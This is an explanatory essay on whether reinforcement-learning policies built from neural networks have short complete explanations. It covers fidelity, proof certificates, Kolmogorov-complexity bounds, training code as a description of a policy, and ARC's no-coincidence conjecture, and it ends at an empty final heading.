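# Whether neural network policies have short explanations that hold for all inputs

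## What a complete explanation of a policy is

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, called an agent, by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment, receives a numerical score after each step, and adjusts its behaviour to collect higher scores. Training produces a policy, which is a function that takes in what the agent observes and returns an action, or a probability for each available action. In current systems the policy is usually a neural network, a long calculation with many adjustable numbers. Training sets these numbers, and nobody can tell what the agent will do by looking at them. Researchers therefore disagree about whether such a policy has a short explanation that holds for every input, and whether anyone could check it. Part of the disagreement comes from different uses of the word "explanation".

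### A small agent and a very large one

Narayanan, Lage and Doshi-Velez (2022), in *(When) Are Contrastive Explanations of Reinforcement Learning Helpful?*, built a simple maze on a grid of 20 by 20 squares, some of them blocked. At each step the agent takes one of five actions, moving one square up, down, left or right, or staying put. A state is a full description of the environment at one moment, which here is just the agent's position (x, y).

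A state feature is one component of a state's description. *Generation of Policy-Level Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (Topin and Veloso, 2019) treats each state as a set of values, one for each feature, as do most methods in this field. For the maze, Narayanan and colleagues used six features: the two coordinates and four yes-or-no values for whether an obstacle blocks each direction.

In one policy that the study's participants had to memorise for this maze, the agent moves up if it is before row 10 and down from row 10 on. If something blocks the move, the agent stays put.

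The maze policies were written as logical rules, without any training. Turning the maze into a learning problem requires a reward, say 1 for arriving at an exit square and 0 for any other move. The return is the total reward over a run. A common version multiplies a reward k steps ahead by $\gamma^k$, with $\gamma$ between 0 and 1, so that an early exit counts for more than a late one. OpenAI's *Part 1*, the opening chapter of its Spinning Up tutorial, describes the aim of reinforcement learning as selecting the policy with the highest expected return.

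A neural network represents a policy through its weights. It takes the features as numbers, and each layer multiplies its inputs by weights, adds constants and applies a simple non-linear function. The final layer gives one score per action, and the softmax function turns these scores into probabilities. The tutorial's example network has two hidden layers of 64 units each. With the maze's six features and five actions, a network of that shape has 4,933 adjustable numbers, while a table of the policy needs at most 400 lines. So in the maze the table is shorter than the network, and it already explains everything the agent does.

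A policy cannot be written out as a table when it has too many inputs to list. The largest policies that developers now train with reinforcement learning are language models that act as agents. In *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models*, Li, Jin and colleagues (2026) identify the policy of such an agent with the model's parameters. The policy maps the whole history of an interaction to probabilities over actions, which are mostly tokens, the small pieces of text that the model writes one after another. *Kimi K3* (2026), the technical report on a model with openly released weights, reports 2.8 trillion parameters, of which 104 billion are active, and describes reinforcement learning on general, agentic and coding tasks. The model accepts up to a million tokens of context. Even if only two different tokens existed, there would be $2^{1{,}000{,}000}$ inputs of that length,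 a number with about 300,000 digits.

### Complete or local, exact or approximate

A complete explanation of a policy is a statement from which a reader can derive the policy's action for every input in a stated set. Narayanan and colleagues write it as a human-readable function $e$ with $e(S) = \pi(S)$, where $\pi$ is the policy and $S$ the state. The up-and-down rule above is a complete explanation of its policy, and so is the 400-line table.

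A local explanation covers the agent's choice in one state, for example that it stayed put at this square because an obstacle blocked the way up. Surveys of the field usually contrast local explanations with global ones, and *TREX* (2026) describes global methods as those that explain an agent's overall behavioural patterns. An explanation can do that without being complete. Some global methods produce a policy summary, which shows what the agent does in a selection of states and leaves the reader to guess the rest. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) counts such summaries among policy-level methods, alongside visual analysis and interpretable policies in the form of a decision tree or an equation. Unlike a summary, a tree or an equation lets the reader work out the action for any state.

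Topin and Veloso argue that local explanations don't give a human supervisor enough information to decide whether to trust an agent, because they don't show what the agent will do next or how competent it is overall. Their own method groups states that the agent treats alike and draws a graph of how the agent moves between groups. This graph can also be used to explain a single decision. Building a complete explanation from local ones is much harder, because it requires a local explanation for every state.

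Then there is the matter of being right. Fidelity is how often the action that an explanation predicts matches the action that the policy takes. *Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling* (2025) gives the usual formula,

$$F = \frac{\text{number of states } s \text{ in } D \text{ with } e(s) = \pi(s)}{\text{number of states in } D},$$

where $D$ is a set of states, $\pi$ the original policy and $e$ the interpretable stand-in for it. An explanation is exact on $D$ if $F = 1$ and approximate otherwise. (The word has a second use. *A Survey on Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes tests in which researchers disturb the features that an explanation marks as critical and take the agent's loss of performance as the fidelity score. Here fidelity always means agreement on actions.)

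An explanation's exactness is separate from how much of the policy it covers. *STACHE* (2025) gives exact explanations of single decisions by searching the states of a discrete environment, and contrasts them with decision trees and programs that cover a whole policy with imperfect fidelity. In the maze study, the trees agreed with the policy on more than 99% of sampled states, so Narayanan and colleagues declined to call them approximations. That seems reasonable for a study of how people read trees. Under the strict definition, though, 99% fidelity falls short, because it allows about four wrong squares in a grid of 400, and the percentage does not show whether those squares matter.

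### The length of a claim and the length of its proof

The length of an explanation is the number of bits, tree nodes or program symbols needed to write it in a stated language. Showing that the explanation is true of the network may take much more writing. A certificate is the additional material, such as a proof, that lets a checker confirm the explanation.

Suppose someone paints part of the maze red and claims that the agent never enters the red zone. The claim is one line long. In a maze of 400 squares, the certificate is also short, because the checker can run the policy from every open square and see whether the agent enters the red zone. If the position can be any pair of real numbers, the checker can't go through every position and needs an argument about whole regions of inputs at once. The claim is far from a complete explanation, since hardly any of the agent's moves follow from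 it, but complete explanations have the same gap between how easy they are to state and how hard they are to check.

*Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (Isac, Refaeli and colleagues, 2025) describes how such arguments work. A verifier is a program that takes a network and a property, and either finds an input that violates the property or concludes that none exists. If it finds one, that input is the whole certificate, because anyone can run it through the network. Proving that no violation exists is much harder. The networks are built from units that output the larger of their input and zero. Once it is fixed which of the two each unit outputs, the network becomes linear and the question is easy, so the verifier splits the problem on one unit after another and builds a tree of cases. At each leaf, the certificate stores a list of multipliers that combine the linear constraints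 into a contradiction, for example that a quantity which must equal zero is at most −2. The tree can grow exponentially with the number of units. A network with two hidden layers of 64 such units has $2^{128}$ combinations of cases, around $3 \times 10^{38}$.

Verifiers rarely need nearly that many, because they can often deduce early on that a unit stays in one case throughout the region. Isac and colleagues give a worked example in which a small network's output must stay above −1 when both inputs lie between 1 and 2. The output is a sum of two non-negative terms with positive weights, so the proof tree has a single node. Proofs are usually larger in practice. The same researchers call existing proofs extremely large, and *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025) warns that recording a whole proof may take a great deal of memory even for a small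 network. The best algorithm of Isac and colleagues shrank proofs by 37% to 82% on average, depending on the benchmark, which is useful but does not prevent exponential growth.

The cleanest measurements of the gap come from small transformers (the kind of network behind language models) that are not agents. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, trained 151 of them to output the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. The explanation is again one line, "the network outputs the maximum." The researchers compared ways of proving how often this one-line claim is true, and found that shorter proofs gave weaker guarantees. Running a network on all 16.8 million possible sequences takes about $2^{47}$ arithmetic operations and establishes the true accuracy, 0.9992 on average. A proof that uses some knowledge of how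 the network's parts fit together needs to examine only sequences with at most three distinct numbers. It takes about $2^{25}$ operations and guarantees an accuracy of at least 0.953. A still shorter proof, at $2^{21}$ operations, guarantees only 0.70.

### Who reads the explanation

Whether an explanation is short also depends on the reader. Narayanan and colleagues showed people a decision tree and a marked square and asked which action the agent would take there. The small trees had four or five leaves and the large ones had nine or ten. Of 87 recruits, 36 failed the practice questions twice and were excluded from the analysis. So a tree with ten leaves is already a large explanation for a person without much training, and a tree with a million leaves is no explanation for them at all.

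The reader's prior knowledge also matters. The study's main purpose was to compare complete trees with contrastive ones, in which some leaves refer readers to a policy they have already learned (the up-and-down rule from above). A contrastive tree can be smaller because it leaves out what the two policies share. But people generally did better with the complete tree when it was the same size or smaller, and no worse when it was larger, so the number of leaves is at best a rough guide to how hard an explanation is to use.

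A program can work through millions of steps and doesn't need familiar concepts, but its computing time is limited. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes the set-up behind the proofs of Gross and colleagues, in which a verifier program takes a network's weights and an explanation and returns a worst-case bound on the network's performance. For a program, the weights alone are already a complete and exact explanation, since it can compute every action from them. Asking whether a policy has a short explanation is therefore only meaningful for a program if the explanation must be shorter than the weights or must reduce the computation needed to check some claim about the policy.

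### Which inputs the explanation covers

The definition of a complete explanation refers to "a stated set" of inputs, and the literature uses three such sets. The most demanding contains every combination of values that the network can accept, including ones that no environment would produce.

A smaller set consists of the reachable states, those that the agent can enter by following its policy in its environment. OpenAI's tutorial gives the probability of a run of $T$ steps as

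$$P(\tau \mid \pi) = \rho_0(s_0)\prod_{t=0}^{T-1} P(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t)\,\pi(a_t \mid s_t),$$

that is, the probability of the starting state, times the probabilities of each action and of what the environment does in response. In a discrete environment a state is reachable if it occurs in some run whose probability is above zero. Take the up-and-down policy and start the agent at the bottom of a column with no obstacles. It climbs to row 10, steps back down to row 9, and then shuttles between the two for ever. It can reach 11 of the 400 squares. On those 11 a shorter rule is exact: move up, except in row 10, where you move down. Apply the same rule to the whole grid, with no obstacles anywhere, and it is wrong in rows 11 to 19, for a fidelity of 55%.

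However, the reachable set can be large. Softmax gives every action a positive probability, so an agent that samples its actions can in principle reach states that nobody will ever see it enter.

The third option is a probability distribution over states, which gives common inputs more weight than rare ones. The guarantees of Gross and colleagues use a distribution in which all sequences are equally likely. A claim about a distribution can hold despite exceptions. For example, an accuracy of 0.9992 over 16.8 million sequences is compatible with about 13,000 errors, and which sequences contain them cannot be determined from the accuracy alone.

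### Six answers

A large trained policy may have no complete explanation much shorter than itself, because no complete explanation can be shorter than the policy's Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs it. A more hopeful view is that every regularity in a network's behaviour has an explanation in the network's structure, whether or not anybody has found it. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to reverse-engineer the network's algorithm from its weights. Others use distillation, in which they train a simpler model, such as a decision tree, to imitate the network and then use it in the network's place. It may also be possible to explain an agent's actions by deriving them from a short statement of its goal. Some researchers explain single decisions rather than the whole policy, often with Shapley values, which give each feature a share of the output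 by averaging its added effect over all the orders in which the features could be revealed.

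## The case that no complete explanation is shorter than the policy

Suppose an agent observes 20 binary features and has two actions. There are $2^{20} = 1{,}048{,}576$ possible states. A policy picks one of the two actions in each state, so there are $2^{1{,}048{,}576}$ possible policies, and a table listing one policy's action in every state takes 1,048,576 bits.

There are far fewer short explanations than policies. There are $2^{k+1}-1$ strings of at most $k$ bits, and in a given language each string describes at most one policy. So fewer than one policy in a thousand has an explanation more than ten bits shorter than its table. This limit holds in every language, though which policies have short explanations can vary.

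Training does not draw policies at random from this collection, though. A network with 1,000 weights of sixteen bits each takes up 16,000 bits, so networks of that shape can express at most $2^{16{,}000}$ policies, or one in $2^{1{,}032{,}576}$ of the total. Whichever of these policies training produces, the weights describe it in about a 65th of the length of the table, so it is one of the rare policies that have a short description.

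The same counting argument applies to weight files as well as tables, since no program can shorten most files of 16,000 bits by much. However, different files can compute the same policy. In a network with 20 inputs and 45 hidden units, reordering the hidden units gives up to $2^{186}$ files for one policy, but ignoring their order saves only 186 bits. Training may allow a much larger saving, because it finds only files that score well. *Convolutional Neural Networks as a Model of the Visual System* (2020), a review of image-recognition networks, cites a study in which researchers could guess as many as 95% of a model's weights from the remaining 5%. The guesses weren't exact copies, but they suggest that a weight file can be longer than necessary to describe what a network does.

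### Parity, and the shortest program in any language

The parity policy takes the first action if an odd number of the 20 features are on, and the second action otherwise. A decision tree tests one feature at a time. If some path ended after testing only 19 features, flipping the untested one would change the correct action but still lead to the same leaf. So every path must test all 20 features, and the tree has $2^{20}$ leaves, as many as the table has lines. In Python, `sum(x) % 2` computes the same policy in ten characters, or 80 bits.

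A network falls in between. Twenty hidden units are enough if unit $k$, for $k$ from 0 to 19, outputs the amount by which the number of active features exceeds $k$, and the final layer adds these outputs with weights 1, −2, 2, −2 and so on. Such a network has 441 parameters, which take up about 7,000 bits at sixteen bits each, nearly ninety times the length of the line of Python.

Anyone who claims that a policy has no short explanation therefore has to fix a language first, or find a measure that hardly depends on the language. Kolmogorov complexity is the usual choice. Let $U$ be a universal machine, one that can run any program. The complexity of a function $f$ with input set $\mathcal{X}$ is

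$$K(f) = \min\{\,|p| : U(p,x) = f(x) \text{ for all } x \in \mathcal{X}\,\},$$

the length in bits of the shortest program $p$ that gives the right output on every input. Switching to another universal machine changes $K$ by at most a constant, because a program for the old machine still works if an interpreter for that machine precedes it. The constant matters little for a function that needs millions of bits. It can matter a lot for an explanation of a few hundred bits, which may be shorter than the interpreter. And the guarantee covers only languages that can express every program. Decision trees have no loops or arithmetic, so for parity the gap between trees and programs doubles with each new feature.

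### A simpler explanation must be wrong somewhere

*The Limits of AI Explainability* (Rao, 2025) applies this measure to explanations, treating each one as a function $g$ with the same input and output spaces as the model $f$. Rao proves that an exact explanation needs $K(f)$ bits, and that if $K(g) < K(f) - c$, where $c$ depends only on the machine, then $f(x) \neq g(x)$ for some input $x$.

Let $K(f)$ be the length of the shortest exact description of $f$. Suppose $g$ is simpler than $f$, so $K(g) < K(f)$, and agrees with it on every input. Two functions that agree on every input are the same function, so the shortest program for $g$ is also a program for $f$. Then $K(f) \le K(g)$, which is a contradiction. The result follows almost directly from the definition of $K$, and the argument uses no facts about neural networks or training.

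"Every input" here means the whole input space, including states the agent can never reach. The theorem guarantees that a shorter explanation is wrong on at least one input but doesn't identify which, so the explanation could be wrong only in those unreachable states.

Rao also claims that a simpler explanation must have an average error above zero under any probability distribution over inputs, but this is false when some inputs have probability zero. Suppose a policy follows a one-line rule in every state that occurs and an arbitrary table everywhere else. The one-line rule is simpler than the policy, and its average error is zero. Rao's proof replaces $f$ with a simpler function that matches it on the inputs that occur, then argues that this function plus some corrections would describe $f$ in fewer than $K(f)$ bits. That doesn't follow, because the corrections also take up bits and there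 may be a great many of them.

For a random two-action policy over $n$ binary features, it is nearly certain that every explanation of up to about $0.18 \cdot 2^n$ bits errs on at least a quarter of all states. Rao proves that one fixed explanation matches the policy on more than three quarters of the states with probability at most $e^{-2^n/8}$, then multiplies this by the number of explanations. The product stays small only up to about $0.18 \cdot 2^n$ bits, which is 189,000 bits for 20 features. This is a severe limit for random policies, but Rao overstates it by extending it to roughly $2^n - n$ bits. With 20 features, an explanation can list the correct action for three quarters of the states in 786,432 bits and name one action for all the others, which makes it right on about seven eighths of the states.

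Some policies output a number, such as a steering angle, that changes gradually as the features change. Rao argues that the length of an explanation for such a policy grows exponentially with the number of features $d$. He divides the input space into small cubes and records one value for each. If the output changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance and the explanation may be off by $\delta$, this takes on the order of $(L/\delta)^d$ cubes. An explanation of that length is therefore always enough, but a shorter one might be too. To show that the length is necessary, Rao gives a second bound, which says that an explanation of $k$ bits has an error of at least about $L \cdot 2^{-k/d}$. Setting this error to $\delta$ and solving for $k$ gives $d \log_2(L/\delta)$, which grows only in proportion to $d$. The most irregular functions of this kind do need exponentially long explanations, but a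 constant steering angle also stays within the limit $L$ and can be explained in one line.

### Explanation length against predictive quality

Unlike random policies, which are useless, trained policies are good at something. If the task is complicated, a policy that performs well must contain some of that complexity, and a complete explanation would have to include it too. Suzuki and Wang (2026) express this argument as an inequality in *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI*.

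In their set-up, a system receives an input $x$ and produces an output $y$ with probability $Q(y \mid x)$. The system may be any computable one, including a language model that picks its words with random numbers. An environment supplies inputs together with the outputs that would be right for them. An explanation $e_x$ covers a single input. It counts as completely faithful if a fixed program can compute from it the probability of every output, to any desired precision. The measure of difficulty is $C(y \mid x)$, the length of the shortest program that prints $y$ when someone supplies $x$. Then

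$$-\log Q(y \mid x) + L\,|e_x| + 2\log(L\,|e_x| + 1) \;\ge\; C(y \mid x) + c.$$

Here $|e_x|$ is the number of characters in the explanation, $L$ is the maximum number of bits per character (7 for plain English text), and $c$ is a constant that is the same for all systems, inputs and outputs. With lengths in bits, the logarithms have base 2. The first term is small when the system gives the right output a high probability. Averaging over the environment gives the same inequality for average values, and the first term becomes the log loss, a standard score for language models.

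To prove it, Suzuki and Wang build a program. Anyone with $x$ and $e_x$ can compute the probability of every output. A standard code then gives probable outputs short codewords, and the codeword for $y$ takes at most $-\log Q(y \mid x) + 4$ bits. A fixed decoder can print $y$ from the explanation and the codeword, so together they form a program for $y$ given $x$, and its length can't be less than $C(y \mid x)$. The term with the factor 2 accounts for marking where the explanation ends, and $c$ accounts for the decoder.

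For example, suppose the right output takes a million bits to describe even when the input is known, and the system gives that output a probability of $2^{-100{,}000}$. A completely faithful explanation then needs 900,000 bits, give or take the constant, which is nearly 130,000 characters of plain text. An explanation of the system on all inputs can't be shorter either.

Suzuki and Wang conclude that four things can't all hold at once: a complex environment, good performance, an explanation that people can understand, and complete faithfulness. They recommend giving up complete faithfulness, and they want AI governance to assume that explanations will always be incomplete. For people to understand an explanation, it must at minimum be short enough to read. A person who reads non-fiction day and night at the average speed gets through about 4 billion bits a year. At that speed, reading the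 weights of a small language model with 7 billion parameters, at eight bits each, would take 14 years. Reading the 2.8 trillion parameters of Kimi K3, also at eight bits each, would take about 5,600 years.

For most reinforcement-learning policies, though, the inequality is uninformative. An agent with five actions produces outputs that take two or three bits to specify, so $C(y \mid x)$ is never larger than a small constant, and $c$ exceeds it. Treating a whole run of a thousand moves as a single output raises the total to at most about 2,300 bits. The inequality can be informative only for agents with long outputs, such as language models that write programs or reports.

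Even there, the inequality gives a much weaker lower bound than counting does, because its bounds for separate inputs can't be added together. If a system has memorised a million random ten-digit telephone numbers and returns the right one for each name, an exact explanation must contain all the numbers, which take about 33 million bits. The inequality, applied to one name at a time, guarantees only the 33 bits of a single number.

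Randomness in the environment doesn't help either. If the right output depends partly on chance, its complexity is high, but no system can predict it well, and the poor score in the first term already accounts for the complexity. Suzuki and Wang point this out. In their example of an environment where the inequality gives a meaningful bound, the right output is always the same long string without any pattern. A system that produces this string reliably must contain it, and so must the explanation.

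They also show that a complicated environment doesn't by itself require a complicated policy. In their construction, the true probabilities differ from a simple formula by a tiny amount on two outputs, one of which takes an enormous number of bits to name. A description of the true probabilities must therefore be enormous, but a system that uses the simple formula performs almost perfectly and has a short explanation.

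Finally, if a short program does the task well, the right-hand side of the inequality is small and no limit follows. Suzuki and Wang doubt that such a program exists for writing text, since no program wrote text well before large language models did. Their guess is reasonable, but it isn't part of the theorem, and they present it as a hypothesis that no calculation can confirm.

### Short programs behind long weight files

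Every bound so far concerns the shortest program, and a weight file may be much longer than that. The parity network is a small example. *Neural Networks Generalize on Low Complexity Data* (2024) generalizes it with a method for turning simple programs into networks. A program of length $L$ with $V$ variables becomes a network at most $4LV$ units wide, and the number of symbols needed to write the network down depends on $L$ and $V$.

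Some trained policies could have short programs behind them. In the MinAtar games, which are simplified versions of Atari video games, the screen is a grid of zeros and ones, and a player can do well by following a few rules (follow the ball, move under it). *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* (2026) uses these games to study whether a language model can write a network's weights directly, without training. According to the paper, most tasks for which people train networks have no such program. As a harder test, the researchers asked Astra, a language model from OpenAI, for a network that recognises handwritten digits, without showing it the images. Astra's network did better than chance but worse than a simple method that compares each image with the average image of each digit, which gets 82.0% of test images right. A trained network of the same shape gets 96.7%. This is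 weak evidence that no short program recognises digits, because one model could fail to find a program in a single reply even if one exists.

A policy trained in a simulator has a short, exact description that nobody has to search for. It consists of the training code, the simulator and the random seed (the number from which the computer generates all its "random" choices). Anyone who runs the code with the same seed on a machine that does the arithmetic in the same order gets exactly the same weights, and the weights give the action for every input the network can accept. Suppose the network has ten million sixteen-bit weights, or 160 million bits, while the training code has 100 lines and the simulator 10,000, with 40 eight-bit characters to a line. The code and simulator together come to about 3.2 million bits and the seed adds 64, so this description is about a fiftieth of the length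 of the weight file.

So the claim that no complete explanation is shorter than the policy is false if "the policy" means the weights. Rao's theorem still holds, because the description is at least $K(f)$ bits long, but $K(f)$ can be small.

*What does it mean to understand a neural network?* (2019) suggests that understanding a network's training code is one way to understand the network. Fewer than 100 lines of code define a network that can learn to recognise objects, and students learn to understand those lines, but the trained weights remain obscure. The paper conjectures that the rules by which brains develop and learn may likewise be far easier to understand than the adult brain.

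A reader can learn from the training code what the agent was rewarded for. But to find out from the code whether the agent will brake in a certain state, the reader must repeat the training, and could then simply run the resulting network. Checking that the code describes the network correctly also requires training the network again and comparing the weights.

The description also isn't short for every network. For an image classifier, it would have to include the training photographs. For a language model, it would have to include the training text, which may be longer than the weights, even if the model was later trained by reinforcement learning in a simulator. If unrecorded chance events in the hardware affected the training, the description has to list those as well.

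### Counting computing time

Rao reads Kolmogorov complexity as the minimal cognitive resources needed to understand a function. The training code is a counterexample, and so is chess. A program that searches every continuation to the end of the game fits on a few pages and never makes a mistake, but no computer could finish calculating its first move. The chess example also weakens Rao's conclusion that no regulation can allow unlimited capabilities while demanding explanations that are both understandable and nearly free of error. His proof relies on the fact that a capable system can be arbitrarily complex, but a short program can play perfect chess.

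A better measure has to charge for time. The computer scientist Leonid Levin proposed adding the logarithm of the running time to the length of the program:

$$Kt(f) = \min_p \{\,|p| + \log_2 t(p)\,\},$$

where $t(p)$ is the number of steps that $p$ takes, here the most it needs for any input. The logarithm makes sense for someone who searches for programs by trying them all. Each extra bit of length doubles the number of candidates, so one bit should cost as much as a doubling of the running time.

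For explanations, though, Levin's measure adds far too few bits for running time. A training run of $10^{18}$ steps adds only 60 bits to the 3.2 million bits of the training code, so the code still ranks far ahead of the weights. Even for the exhaustive chess program, which would take something like $10^{120}$ steps, the running time would add only about 400 bits.

A fixed time limit works better. It allows only programs that give the action for any state within $T$ steps, where $T$ is the number of steps the network needs, about 20 million additions and multiplications for ten million weights. Retraining the network would exceed this limit. A program can still contain the weights, either in full or compressed, or some other rule that computes the same actions in fewer steps.

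*From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) develops a measure of this kind for data. In the notation of *Compositional Objectives* (2026), it is

$$\mathrm{MDL}_T(D) = \min_{P \in \mathcal{P}_T}\{\,\ell(P) + \mathbb{E}_D[-\log_2 p_P(D)]\,\},$$

where $\mathcal{P}_T$ contains the programs that respect the time limit, $\ell(P)$ is the length of program $P$, and the second term is the average number of bits needed to record the data $D$ with the help of the program's predictions. The length of the best program is called the epiplexity of the data. It measures the structure that an observer with limited computing time can find, and the second term measures what looks random to that observer.

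For a policy, the data would be the list of its actions in all states. The first term is then the length of a rule, and the second is the length of the list of exceptions to it. Suppose a short rule gives the right action in 99% of the 1,048,576 states from the opening example, and the exceptions follow no pattern. Naming the 10,500 or so exceptions takes about 85,000 bits. The rule alone is enough for 99% fidelity, but a complete and exact explanation also needs those 85,000 bits.

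### Where the limit still holds

The clearest remaining case is a policy that contains a lot of arbitrary information. If someone trains a network to memorise a million coin flips, then almost certainly no exact explanation is much shorter than a million bits, however much computing time the reader has. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* suggests that a short description can still capture all the structure in the network's actions. Pure coin flips have almost no epiplexity, because the best model of them is the single line "all outcomes are equally likely". That line does not predict any of the actions, so it is not a complete explanation of the policy.

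It is not known whether an ordinary trained policy has a short complete explanation. Finding a short program for the policy would prove that $K(f)$ is small, but there is no comparable way to prove that it is large. Gregory Chaitin proved that a consistent system of axioms can't show that any object's complexity exceeds a certain limit, which depends on the axioms. This method therefore can't prove that a particular large network has no short explanation. If the explanation must run within a time limit of $T$ steps, the question can be settled in principle by running every shorter program for $T$ steps on every input. There are about $2^{1{,}001}$ programs of up to 1,000 bits to check.

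The limit applies only to explanations that determine the policy's action on every input in the set. A narrower claim, such as the one about the red zone in the maze, can be true even if the policy's shortest exact description is very long.

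## The case that every regularity in a network has an explanation

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that develops methods for analysing the internal workings of neural networks, works on claims like the one about the red zone. Suppose an agent never enters the zone on any possible input, and there are far more inputs than anyone could test. Almost no network with random weights would behave like that. ARC holds that such a surprising regularity always has a reason in the network's structure, and that someone could in principle write that reason in a formal language, at about the length of the network itself.

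Only a program could use an explanation of that length. For a policy with ten million weights, the explanation might consist of ten million numbers that are no easier for a person to read than the weights. The program receives the explanation along with the weights and uses it to save computing time. It could calculate how often the agent enters the red zone without running the policy on one input after another.

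### Searching for explanations during training

Paul Christiano, who founded ARC, made an early version of the argument in 2022. ARC's *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?* supposes that researchers already have a formal definition of an explanation and a program that checks candidates against it. Finding an explanation is then a search problem, much as training is a search for good weights.

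If an explanation never needs more parameters than the network it explains, the search for one looks manageable. For example, the words "happy" and "smile" tend to occur together in the output of GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion parameters. The hope is that an explanation of this fact needs at most 175 billion parameters. Someone who found the network by trying every setting of its weights could then find the explanation the same way, in no more time. Real training changes the weights in small steps, so it would have to be possible to update the explanation at each step with changes that are no larger. Christiano thought this plausible but didn't prove it.

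He also saw that the simple hope fails in the Game of Life. Each cell of a grid is alive or dead, and a fixed rule determines its next state from the current states of its neighbours. The rule fits in about 200 bits, but regularities on the grid can have much longer explanations. A glider, for example, is a pattern of five live cells that travels diagonally, so it can link what happens in one place to what happens later in another. Some regularities might depend on a pattern of 250 cells, and such patterns have no maximum size.

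Christiano responds that gliders cause a noticeable correlation only if they often arise by chance, so a computer that simulates random cells for as long as the system runs will come across gliders about as quickly as the system produces them. On this view, an explanation can be any length, but finding it should take no more computation than finding the network and running it. Christiano had no strong argument that this holds in the worst case, and no convincing counterexample.

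### A conjecture about coincidences

All this assumes that an explanation exists. ARC's *A computational no-coincidence principle* bases this assumption on the mathematician Timothy Gowers's proposal that apparently outrageous coincidences in mathematics always have a reason. For example, mathematicians believe that each digit makes up a tenth of the decimals of pi, though nobody has proved it. If 11% of the decimals were threes, they would expect to find out why.

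An explanation for a regularity need not be a proof. Prime numbers that leave a remainder of 3 when divided by 4 are, in a certain sense, more common than those that leave a remainder of 1. Mathematicians understand roughly why, but they can prove it only by assuming unproved strong forms of the Riemann hypothesis.

ARC turned the idea into a precise conjecture about circuits. A circuit is reversible if every gate in it turns different inputs into different outputs. Let $C$ be a reversible circuit with $3n$ input bits and $3n$ output bits, and let $Z(C)$ be the property that no input ending in $n$ zeros has an output ending in $n$ zeros. The conjecture is that there is a verifier $V$, a program that runs in polynomial time, which takes a circuit $C$ and a string $w$ and meets two conditions:

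- for every $C$ with the property $Z(C)$, there is a string $w$, of length polynomial in the size of $C$, with $V(C, w) = 1$;
- for 99% of random reversible circuits $C$, no such string exists.

The string $w$ is the explanation. To see why the property would be an outrageous coincidence, take $n = 10$. The circuit has 30 input bits, and $2^{20} = 1{,}048{,}576$ inputs end in ten zeros. If the circuit scrambles its inputs like a random permutation, each of these has a 1 in 1,024 chance of an output that also ends in ten zeros. So there should be about 1,024 such cases. The probability that there are none is

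$$(1 - 2^{-10})^{2^{20}} \approx e^{-1024},$$

or about $10^{-445}$. Yet some circuits do have the property. A circuit that flips all 30 bits turns ten final zeros into ten final ones, and that one sentence explains why it never produces a case.

ARC chose this odd property because simpler ones made the conjecture trivial. The first property it considered was that a circuit outputs 1 on every input. A verifier could check this without an explanation by running the circuit on a few random inputs and accepting if it output 1 each time. Random sampling doesn't work for $Z(C)$ once $n$ is large. At $n = 100$, a random trial on a scrambling circuit has a $2^{-100}$ chance of finding a counterexample, so a thousand trials without one are almost no evidence that $Z(C)$ holds.

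### How hard the conjecture is to settle

The conjecture is a weaker form of NP = coNP. A question is in NP if every "yes" has a certificate that a program can check in polynomial time, and in coNP if every "no" has one. The question of whether some input ending in zeros has an output ending in zeros is in NP, because such an input is itself the certificate. $Z(C)$ is the claim that no such input exists, and the claim about the red zone has the same form.

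Testing for $Z(C)$ is at least as hard as any problem in coNP. Any circuit $B$ with $n$ input bits and one output bit can be turned into a circuit $C$ that takes three blocks of $n$ bits, $x$, $y$ and $z$, leaves $x$ and $y$ unchanged, and flips every bit of $z$ if $B(x) = 0$. If the last $n$ bits of the input are zeros, the last $n$ bits of the output are zeros exactly when $B(x) = 1$. So $Z(C)$ holds exactly when $B$ never outputs 1, and a short certificate for $Z(C)$ would also prove that $B$ never outputs 1. If $V$ had to reject every circuit without the property, and not just 99% of random ones, the conjecture would be equivalent to NP = coNP, which most computer scientists believe to be false.

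The weaker version may never be settled. If NP = coNP and at most 1% of random circuits have the property, then a verifier that makes no mistakes exists and the conjecture is true. A disproof would therefore show that NP and coNP differ, which would solve the P versus NP problem. ARC also suspects that the conjecture can't be proved from the standard axioms of mathematics, because nobody can rule out that some circuit has the property by chance. It still thinks researchers could find a particular verifier that probably works.

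Even a verifier that works would accept some false claims. For example, a circuit for $n = 10$ might leave its first ten bits alone and scramble the other twenty. Only 1,024 cases would then matter, each with a 1 in 1,024 chance of violating the property, so the circuit has the property with probability about $1/e$, or 37%. $V$ must accept the circuits that have it, and when $n$ is large, $V$ probably can't distinguish them from the others of this kind, so it will accept those too. An explanation in ARC's sense makes a claim plausible but doesn't confirm it the way a certificate does. In the red zone example, $V$ could accept an explanation of why an agent never enters the zone even though the agent does enter it on some input.

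The limit on length is also loose. An explanation of polynomial length could be far longer than the circuit it explains. If the length grows with the square of the circuit's size, for example, a circuit with a million gates could have an explanation about a million times as long as the circuit. ARC believes that a nearly linear length is probably enough, but the conjecture doesn't require explanations to be that short.

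The circuits are also not neural networks. In *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* (2025), John Dunbar and Scott Aaronson looked for networks that could replace them. They proved that a very wide network with random weights, given a natural choice of settings, has nearly independent outputs on different inputs exactly when its activation function (the function each unit applies to its input) is non-linear and averages zero over a normal distribution. Tanh meets both conditions. The common ReLU function, which outputs the larger of its input and zero, averages about 0.4, so it qualifies only if one subtracts that average.

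A positive average gives the activations for all inputs a shared component. This makes different inputs look more alike after every layer, so similar outputs need no special reason. With a zero average, the resemblance between inputs fades with each layer, and a constant output on many inputs would be a coincidence. The theorem describes what to expect by chance, but it doesn't show that departures from this have short explanations.

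### Best guesses in place of proofs

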